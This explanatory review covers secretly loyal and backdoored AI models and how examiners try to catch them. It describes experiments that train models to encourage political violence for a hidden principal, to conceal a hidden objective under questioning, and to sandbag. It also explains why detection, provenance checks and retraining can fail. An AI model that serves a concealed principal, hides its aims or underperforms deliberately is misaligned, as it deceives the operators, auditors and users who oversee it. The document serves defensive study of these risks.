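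The promised review is a form of separation of duties. However, xAI already had a review process in May, so the new rule helps only if the software blocks any change that a second person has not approved. Outsiders can check the published prompts for suspicious instructions, but they can't easily confirm that Grok receives the same text, and they can't learn anything about the weights from it. Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected so many conversations. An instruction that applied only to questions about one company or one person might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

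### Secret loyalties

In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of work by Joe Kwon and colleagues. If someone at the company had arranged it on purpose and concealed it, Grok would have had what Kwon and colleagues call a *secret loyalty*. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. This actor, the *principal*, could be an executive, a company or a government.

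A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, made the concern prominent. People who try to seize power normally need many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. That obstacle could disappear if AI systems did much of the work of these soldiers and officials and secretly obeyed one person. Kwon and colleagues add that leading AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting.

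Secret loyalties differ in when they operate and what they make the model do. An ordinary backdoor is narrow, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own way to help whoever it secretly serves. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists a loyalty that needs no password among the three attacks of greatest concern. According to the paper, the danger becomes catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then tamper with the development of its successors.

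Company leaders and senior engineers would be best placed to install a secret loyalty in a model, according to the 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, because they have direct access to the training systems and can get around security and monitoring. The essay also predicts that several governments will gain covert insiders at the leading companies.

#### The first experiments

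In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

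All three models showed the planted behavior in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. They showed it in at most one in 40 conversations where the user's views were not extreme enough, and at most one in 100 where a different politician would have benefited. The models still learned the loyalty when the poisoned conversations were diluted to about 3% of the data. Another AI model could pick out many of the poisoned examples, though less accurately as they became rarer.

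These models only encouraged users in conversation. They did not make plans, operate equipment or look for chances to help the politician. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* later used a reward signal to make the smallest model's responses more varied, and the model also began trying to discredit the politician's opponents. That experiment covered only one small model and one politician, and another AI model did nearly all of the judging.

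### Reasons to doubt that a small group could do it reliably

Training often teaches a model something broader than the trainer intended. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models began endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans. Someone who tried to make a model favor North Korea's leader might end up with one that praised dictators in general, which evaluators would probably notice.

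*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises this objection but doubts that it will stop an attacker, because Phantom Transfer and the narrow loyalty both worked roughly as intended. The evidence is more mixed. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples that showed the model when not to act, it wrongly helped other politicians in 19% of the relevant tests. They fixed this with thousands of extra examples and repeated testing. A saboteur would have to do the same work without colleagues noticing the data, computing time or test results.

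Later training can also erase a planted loyalty. A loyalty installed in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive the last three months, then any updates the company makes after release. The essay concludes that the saboteur would also need to train the model to resist correction, which is a second difficult task. Hu and colleagues showed that a fixed command can survive clean post-training, but nobody has demonstrated a broad loyalty, which might be more or less durable. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone else, though they thought this could soon change.

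A lone researcher would probably need an AI system's help with so much work, and would then have to explain the plan to it in fairly plain language. The company may log that conversation, but an insider could try to corrupt the monitoring too. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens for harmful content.

Lamerton, Roger, Draganov, Banerjee and Davidson, who produced much of this research, all coauthored Kwon's 2026 paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Their agreement that the threat is serious is therefore not independent confirmation, although they have also published several of the strongest reasons for doubt.

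The doubts apply mainly to broad loyalties, which a military saboteur may not need. A saboteur who wanted a targeting model to ignore vehicles with a certain marking would need only a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor of this kind for comparison, using text rather than images. It worked almost every time after training on fewer than 1,000 examples.

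## 2019 to 2026: what independent examiners can find in a trained model

Suppose someone has secretly trained a targeting model to ignore vehicles with a certain marking. An independent team receives the weights, the program that runs them and perhaps the training data. The team will not find a line of code about the marking, because the model learned to ignore it through training.

### The nuclear verifier's tasks

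An Air Force verifier reads the source code, traces each part to a requirement, looks for parts that never run, and tests the finished program.

Examiners can still check the ordinary code around the weights by reading it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an *architecture backdoor*, in which the attacker leaves the data and weights alone and alters one of the standard mathematical operations that make up the network. A careful programmer could notice the change. The weights are much harder to read, because the effect of each one depends on the numbers that reach it, and those depend on most of the weights in earlier layers.

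Tracing fails for a similar reason. A branch in a launch program usually has one purpose, so a verifier can ask which requirement it serves. But a weight typically contributes a little to many behaviors, and each behavior depends on many weights. The verifier can instead ask why each source of training data was included, but the answer can be no more reliable than the developer's records.

The search for unused parts has a closer counterpart. A network consists of *neurons*, small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number called an *activation*. Neurons that take part in a backdoor often have low activations on ordinary inputs. In a defense called Fine-Pruning, the examiner runs clean examples through the network and removes the neurons that hardly respond, much as a developer would delete dead code. But some of these neurons may handle rare, legitimate situations, and a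 saboteur could train the network so that the backdoor uses the same neurons as normal work.

Testing changes the most. Statement coverage tells a verifier which lines of a program have not run. In a simple network, the same multiplications and additions take place whatever the input is, so a single test achieves full coverage. The conditions are in the numbers. Take a neuron with three inputs, each of them 0 or 1, that computes

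max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

The neuron outputs 0.5 when all three inputs are 1, and zero for the other seven combinations. It therefore detects a three-part trigger, but it has no branch that a coverage tool could report as untested. It resembles the disguised authorization line that ran for every message and still contained a backdoor.

Testers could still miss a backdoor if they instead required every neuron to be active in at least one test, because a backdoor can depend on an unusual combination of neurons that are each often active. They can't test every combination. Even 300 neurons that can each be on or off have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, and large models have far more neurons.

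### Ways to look for a backdoor

#### Searching for the trigger

In *trigger inversion*, the examiner works backward from a wrong answer to the input that would cause it. An early method of this kind, Neural Cleanse, tests an image classifier one label at a time. For each label t, a computer searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every picture. It does this by minimizing

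L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

averaged over a set of clean pictures x. Here f is the classifier, L is the loss, p is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that determines where the patch covers the picture. The last term penalizes large patches, and λ sets how heavily.

It should take a large patch to make a classifier without a backdoor read every road sign as a speed limit, whereas a sticker was enough for the BadNets classifier. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious.

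The method assumes that the trigger is a small patch and that the list of possible wrong answers is short. Some attackers instead use an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car, which a search for patches may miss. A language model can produce almost any text, so the examiner may not know which output to work back from. Words are also harder to search than pixels, because a computer can adjust a color gradually but has to jump from one word to another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token triggers.

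#### Examining weights and activations

*Weight analysis* can be done without running the suspect model. The examiner collects many clean and sabotaged models of the same type, looks for statistical differences between the two groups' weights, and checks whether the suspect model resembles the sabotaged ones.

Other methods use the activations a particular input produces. A *probe* is a simple formula that uses activations to predict, for example, whether the model is about to write unsafe code. Hubinger and colleagues used probes to detect when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can often name, such as "government regulation." All these methods depend on which inputs the examiner chooses. If none contains the trigger, the activations may look normal.

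#### Comparing versions

A bit-for-bit comparison of two versions of a model reveals little, because even a short round of honest training can change nearly every weight. The examiner can instead run the same text through both versions and compare the activations. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues gave the differences in activations to an AI agent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent identified the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

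Comparing a model with an earlier version is promising against an operator who secretly adds a short round of training at the end. It is less useful against a curator who poisoned the original data, because there may be no clean earlier version. An operator could also mix the poisoned examples with ordinary ones, which would probably make the difference harder to detect.

### TrojAI

The most systematic test of these methods was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The program focused on finished models from outside suppliers, where the buyer often cannot see the training data. It mostly did not cover searching that data for poison.

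TrojAI worked as a series of contests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and other test teams prepared collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Four research teams wrote detectors to tell them apart, and outsiders could enter through a public leaderboard. The first contest, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered text classification, object detection, software agents that learn by trial and error, and programs that recognize malicious files or network traffic. Large language models followed in April 2024.

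Reese and colleagues reached several conclusions from these contests:

- **Weight analysis** was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set of similar models. It became much less effective on large ones, where the statistical signs of a backdoor were too faint.
- **Trigger inversion** took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.
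- **Detectors did not travel well.** One that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work for each new type of model.
- **Nobody could reliably remove a backdoor.** The teams could weaken one, but could not be certain that the repaired model was clean.

The need for a reference set would seriously handicap a military examiner, because a weapon program may have only one model of its type, and training hundreds more for comparison would be expensive.

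The researchers also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which they called *natural Trojans*. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a backdoor. Natural Trojans are worth finding, but they make it hard to accuse anyone, because such a flaw may arise even when nobody was careless.

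Detectors can also cause false alarms. If sabotage is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will flag far more clean models than sabotaged ones, just as worried colleagues would mostly report honest employees. An agency would need a second method to tell the two apart, or it would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Reese and colleagues were most pessimistic about large language models, which they called "a security crisis." A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They argued that this makes traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. TrojAI worked on these models only in its last year, so it had less time to adapt its methods to them than to image classifiers. The final report recommends that organizations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use. It also recommends controlling data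 sources and monitoring models in service.

### The hidden-objective audit of 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different approach in 2025. Instead of asking a detector for a yes or a no, they let people investigate a single sabotaged model. They prepared the model in three steps:

1. They trained a language model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
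2. They trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It then exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores.
3. They trained it not to reveal this aim, even under persistent questioning.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model through the kind of interface customers use, and did not find the objective.

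The successful teams examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to conceal its objective when it answered as an assistant, but the concealment did not fully carry over to text it wrote as the user.

The experiment is good evidence that access matters, but it can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, because teams got both or neither. Only one team lacked them, and it might have failed for other reasons. The data also contained documents that openly described the biases. A real saboteur might leave similar evidence, since Hu and colleagues found that documents stating a rule in plain prose worked best for planting a backdoor. However, the hidden objective in the experiment affected many ordinary answers. A function that switches on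 only for one vehicle marking would give investigators much less to notice.

### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and nobody can use the same team twice on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues instead had an AI agent examine 56 sabotaged models. All were versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, and each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

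The researchers planted the behaviors with either sample conversations or invented documents, then trained the models not to admit to them. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
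| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that starts many texts for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that has the suspect model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

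Tools that work on activations did worse overall than the three with a helper model. Altering models to make them more honest was harmful, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. With one, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 by conversation alone.

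This seems to conflict with the 2025 audit, in which the teams with inside access did best. The training data may have mattered more than the weights, since the AuditBench agent had no access to the data. The agent may also have struggled to use the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored or misread clear evidence from a tool. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better.

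The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models but only 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and had gone through the stronger training against admitting it, a combination that a saboteur would presumably choose. For that group, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

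One of the 14 behaviors resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by conversation alone. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. With this method, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against admitting the behavior. An examiner may therefore be able to extract a trigger without guessing it, at least if the trigger appeared in the training text.

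These rates probably overstate how well an examiner would do against real sabotage. Short, narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces inside a model, and the agent knew there was something to find. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an investigator who gave a weapon program ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would cause a long delay.

A model may also hide ability rather than an objective. In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether examiners could identify *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that conversation alone was not enough. A sandbagging military model would work poorly when commanders needed it, and examiners might attribute that to ordinary weakness.

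### Who the outside evaluators depend on

Even skilled examiners need access and the freedom to report, and AI companies began to offer more of both in the autumn of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what it publishes. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, and it supplies the equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

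OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms, which compare with the nuclear rules as follows.

| | Air Force NSCCA | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of examiners | Program office, with the Safety Center's approval | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI must approve each person |
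| Money | Government | METR relies on donations | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Power to hold back findings | None for the developer; the report goes straight to the Safety Center | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can request redactions; no publishing on internal-only models |
| Secrecy of the tests | Developer may not learn the methods | Team uses Anthropic's equipment | Team uses OpenAI's equipment |

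#### Money

According to its website, METR relies on donations. This makes it more financially independent than a contractor would be, although companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

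#### Redactions

Anthropic used its right to redact on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence had been redacted. These terms were better than earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), though it redacted nothing.

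Redaction is compatible with the nuclear standard if someone with authority still sees the full findings. NSCCA reports are not public either, but the Safety Center reads them and can refuse to certify the weapon. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of the company's managers but belongs to the same organization. Under Transluce's terms, no outside body comparable to the Safety Center receives the complete findings.

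#### Access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that it does not have that level of access. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused.

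Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Its members cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An employee who suspected a colleague of sabotage could therefore tell Apollo, but the public might never hear of it.

Companies can also refuse access altogether. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A contractor that turns away the verifiers of nuclear-critical software cannot get that software certified.

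#### Secrecy of the tests

Testing a model on the company's equipment helps protect its weights, but it might let an insider watch the examination. Someone with access to the logs could learn which triggers the evaluators had tried, or alter the results. The Air Force verifiers of the F-35A were in a similar position when Lockheed Martin's engineers operated the laboratory for them. Evaluators could reduce the problem by running some tests on a copy of the model in a laboratory the company does not control, but the company would then have to send its weights off-site.

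### How much assurance they add

Supporters of these arrangements argue that testing only the finished model comes too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that serious problems can arise inside a company long before release, and that some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. This argument is even stronger for sabotage, which leaves most of its traces outside the finished model. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo relevant training data, saved copies of models from different stages of training, and records of changes to the training process. A saboteur would then have to hide the evidence in those records as well as in the model's answers, and deceive examiners who report to different managers.

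The detection experiments partly support this view. Three of four teams found a well-hidden objective, and an AI agent with fairly simple tools found more than half of the behaviors in AuditBench. An insider who can't be sure of escaping detection may decide not to try.

None of this would justify declaring a model free of sabotage. The examiners in these experiments failed often, and mostly against hidden behavior broader than a single well-chosen trigger. Better tools would not necessarily solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no efficient inspection can find a backdoor, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that standard cryptography is secure, that the model uses a particular kind of learning based on random features, and that the saboteur controls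 the random numbers used in training.

Apollo is investigating whether models work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehavior that arose in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward signals. Neither is looking specifically for a function that a developer planted. Either could find one by chance, but the developer who planted it may be among the people explaining the training records to the evaluators. NSCCA teams start from the assumption that a defect may be deliberate. An AI evaluator who did the same would have to check the records against the original files and ask who made each change.

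## 2020 to 2026: controlling data, training runs and weights

An evaluator can find out who changed a training set only if the developer recorded the change at the time. For nuclear-critical code, the record covers the source, the tool chain and the delivered file. A comparable record for a model would have to include every training example, the rules for filtering and labeling, the training code and its libraries, the settings, the order of the examples, the random numbers and each saved copy of the weights. Any later fine-tuning would need its own record of the same items.

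In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It advises defense contractors, owners of national security systems and others to protect data against insiders as soon as they receive it.

### Fingerprints and signed records of origin

A hash can serve as a fingerprint for a data set, as it does for a program. A single hash shows only that something in the set has changed. To locate the change, a developer can build a *Merkle tree* by hashing each document, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until one hash remains. If two copies of a data set have different top hashes, an examiner can follow the mismatch down the tree and find one altered document among 300 million in about 29 steps.

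NSA recommends that suppliers sign the original data and that anyone who changes the data sign the new version. The signed entries go into a ledger that people can add to but not edit, which helps ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data." If someone permanently crops a picture, the developer should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The developer should also check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

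Under these rules, a curator who relabels 500 pictures after approval either leaves a signed entry or causes a mismatch. But if the curator poisons the pictures before anyone signs them, the poisoned pictures also get a valid signature, because a signature shows who approved the data but doesn't show that the data are harmless.

A record of where data came from can still contain evidence of tampering that the data do not. In Phantom Transfer, for example, the clearest evidence was the instruction given to the model that wrote the data. A useful record therefore includes both where each example came from and how people or programs produced it.

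Industry was still working out how to keep such records in September 2025. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting that month discussed extending SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, to data sets, models and fine-tuning. Some developers have made their own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that lists tracking each source, processing step and access permission, along with controls on outside data vendors and annotators. A published framework is evidence of a company's intentions, but outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly its staff follow it.

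### Two people for every change

NSA asks the person who changes data to sign the change, but does not ask for a second person to approve it. An insider with a valid key could therefore add poisoned examples and sign the change, and the only risk would be getting identified later.

A developer could apply the two-person rule by programming the training system to start only if two people have signed every change to the data and training code. The software has to enforce this, because people can get around a review process, as someone did at xAI.

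The second person must also be able to recognize a wrong change. This is realistic for training code, which is ordinary code and much smaller than the data. A change to the loss function may be only a few lines long, and reviewers can hold it to the same standards as other critical software. The programs that filter data and calculate rewards should be reviewed just as strictly, because one line in a filter can determine whether millions of documents are kept or removed.

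Data are harder to approve. Suppose a curator submits 20,000 labeled pictures of vehicles, of which 100 are poisoned, and the approver looks at 200 chosen at random. The approver has about a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned pictures. To reduce that to 1%, the approver would have to look at about 900, and would still have to notice what was wrong with the poisoned ones.

Approvers may do better by asking why the project needs a source, who produced it and whether its size makes sense. They could then spot the half a million documents that Hu and colleagues needed, but probably not the 250 that made models produce gibberish.

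Requiring two approvals also fails if both people are corrupt. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a foreign intelligence service. Such a service could try to recruit the approver too.

### Signed weights

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a tool for signing finished models of any file format and size. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first full version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the recipient gives the tool the model, the signature and the identity of the expected signer, and the tool checks whether they match.

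Signing a model protects it as it passes from one group to another. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Developers can sign with their own keys, with certificates they issue themselves, or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. A classified program would presumably keep its own keys.

Like a recorded hash, a signature does not protect against an operator who changed the weights before they were signed. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, therefore also wants signed records of a model's history. It approved *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper on tamper-proof records, in September of that year. Two months earlier, *From Model to Trust* (2025), a SciPy talk, described how to extend OpenSSF's method to data sets and other files that belong to a model. An examiner could then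 start with the weights and follow the hashes back to the data and code.

But an operator could train on extra data and leave it out of the record they sign. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which also recommends signing weights and data, notes that nobody can check weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. Someone has to train the model again to confirm that the record is complete.

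### Repeating the training

A second team could do the equivalent of the Air Force's final rebuild by repeating the training with the recorded data, code and settings, then comparing the resulting weights with the operator's. The two sets should differ if the operator used unrecorded data, added a short round of training or edited the weights by hand, but they usually differ even when everyone is honest.

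#### Why honest runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most large models, splits a long sum among thousands of units that work at the same time, and different chips split it differently. On a single chip, the order of addition can depend on which unit finishes first. Training on four chips instead of two also changes how the partial sums are grouped.

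Each difference is tiny, but the new weights determine the next adjustment, so the two runs diverge. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), these differences can cause two runs with the same configuration to produce meaningfully different models.

If the second team accepted weights that were close but not identical, a saboteur could hide small changes that only an exact match would rule out. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies in which attackers forged the evidence for an earlier scheme that accepted close matches.

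#### Exact repeats on the same equipment

A training run is easiest to repeat exactly when both teams have the same equipment. An exact repeat generally requires the same number of GPUs, the same division of work between them and the same library versions, according to *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide from the chip maker AMD. It also makes training slower. *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to schedule part of the calculation, reports that the loss can reach 37.9% of the usual speed. But the Chinese company DeepSeek built exact repeatability into the training of a leading model with "minimal performance overhead," according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and used it for purposes such as debugging.

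Using identical equipment makes sabotage harder to find. If both teams use the same corrupt library, they will produce the same backdoor and their weights will match, just as two copies of Ken Thompson's backdoored compiler would produce the same output. Repeating the training on another manufacturer's chips would be more like David Wheeler's test, which uses an unrelated compiler.

#### Exact repeats on different equipment

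Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches between three types of NVIDIA GPU. They calculated in 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which usually erased the differences. Occasionally a value lay so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounded it up and another rounded it down. The first team therefore recorded its rounding choices in such cases, and the second team copied them, needing only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step.

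Both teams also put hashes of the weights from different stages of training into a Merkle tree. If the top hashes differed, the teams could find the point where their runs diverged with about 17 comparisons in a run of 80,000 steps. Investigators could then ask who had access to the system at that moment.

A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding record. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the trainer plant a backdoor of their choice, because the second team uses the record only to choose between two nearly equal values. They leave open what else someone might achieve by falsifying the record.

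In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 1.61 billion weights, so that others could repeat any step exactly on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors. They made every machine add numbers in the same order and round in the same way. They also calculated each random number from a starting value, the *seed*, and its position in the sequence. The model received the training documents in a fixed order, however many GPUs were in use. These measures made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. Gensyn, the company behind the model, could train it on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model had received, and Gensyn's model did worse on most tests.

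*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of a trend toward less precise numbers. Four-bit numbers have so few digits that a processor can often add thousands of their products without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The system checks when this is the case and recalculates the remaining results exactly. It produced identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, but only for 200 steps, compared with the 80,957 that Donaghy and colleagues completed.

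| | Size of model | Chips that matched | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million and 117 million weights | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–61% with larger inputs, 15–77% with smaller ones |

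The baselines differ, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Rhyner and colleagues measured the extra time only on AMD chips, for models of 8 to 14 billion weights.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem." Much of its evidence comes from running finished models rather than training them, but later results from *CertiSum* support the claim. Nobody in this group has repeated the full training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights on another maker's chips.

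A trainer could instead supply a mathematical proof that they followed the recorded procedure, so nobody would need to repeat the work. Such proofs are still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took about six seconds for a similar step.

#### What a match proves

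A match shows that the recorded data and code produced the weights. If the data contain poison or the training code contains a malicious line, the second team will reproduce the backdoor, just as an honest rebuild reproduces a backdoor in the source code. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not remove biases from a model. But the audit prevents a saboteur from using secret data, so examiners know that the cause of any planted behavior is in the files they have.

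The second team also has to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues used 48 GPUs for about four weeks, which is too much work for one ordinary machine, so they invite many volunteers to check a few steps each. But sabotage might take only a few steps, and if volunteers together checked a random tenth of the run, they would miss a change confined to three steps about 73% of the time. A military program could split the whole run among machines working at the same time, because each stretch starts from a saved copy of the weights.

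Fixing the random numbers can also help against Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, which depend on the saboteur controlling these numbers. The verifiers could prevent that control by choosing the seed themselves after the developer has frozen the data and code.

### Separate models and a vote

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and limit what it can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, did this for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list:

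1. Divide the training data into groups that do not overlap. A formula assigns each example to a group using only the example's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Show each new picture to all the models, and choose the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose there are 25 models, and 17 of them call a picture a truck, six call it a tank and two give other answers. A saboteur does the most damage by turning "truck" votes into "tank" votes. With five corrupted models, "truck" would still win 12 to 11, so the saboteur would need to corrupt six for "tank" to win.

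In general, the number of corrupted models that cannot change the result is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the next label. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the second label and 0 if it would not. Here the answer is five either way.

An operator who sees a vote of 17 to 6 knows that five or fewer added examples cannot have decided it, even without knowing which examples are bad. A single added example could have decided a vote of 13 to 12, so the operator could have a person look at the picture when the vote is close.

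#### When it limits a curator

The guarantee is limited by the number of poisoned examples, and a curator can usually add more than five. Levine and Feizi assigned pictures to groups using a formula that adds up their pixel values, regardless of who supplied them. Six pictures chosen without regard to the formula have about a 52% chance of landing in six different groups. A curator who knows the formula can make sure they do by slightly changing a pixel or two. A curator who adds a few hundred pictures would almost certainly reach all 25 groups. Each model might need many poisoned pictures before it changed its vote, but the guarantee does not establish that.

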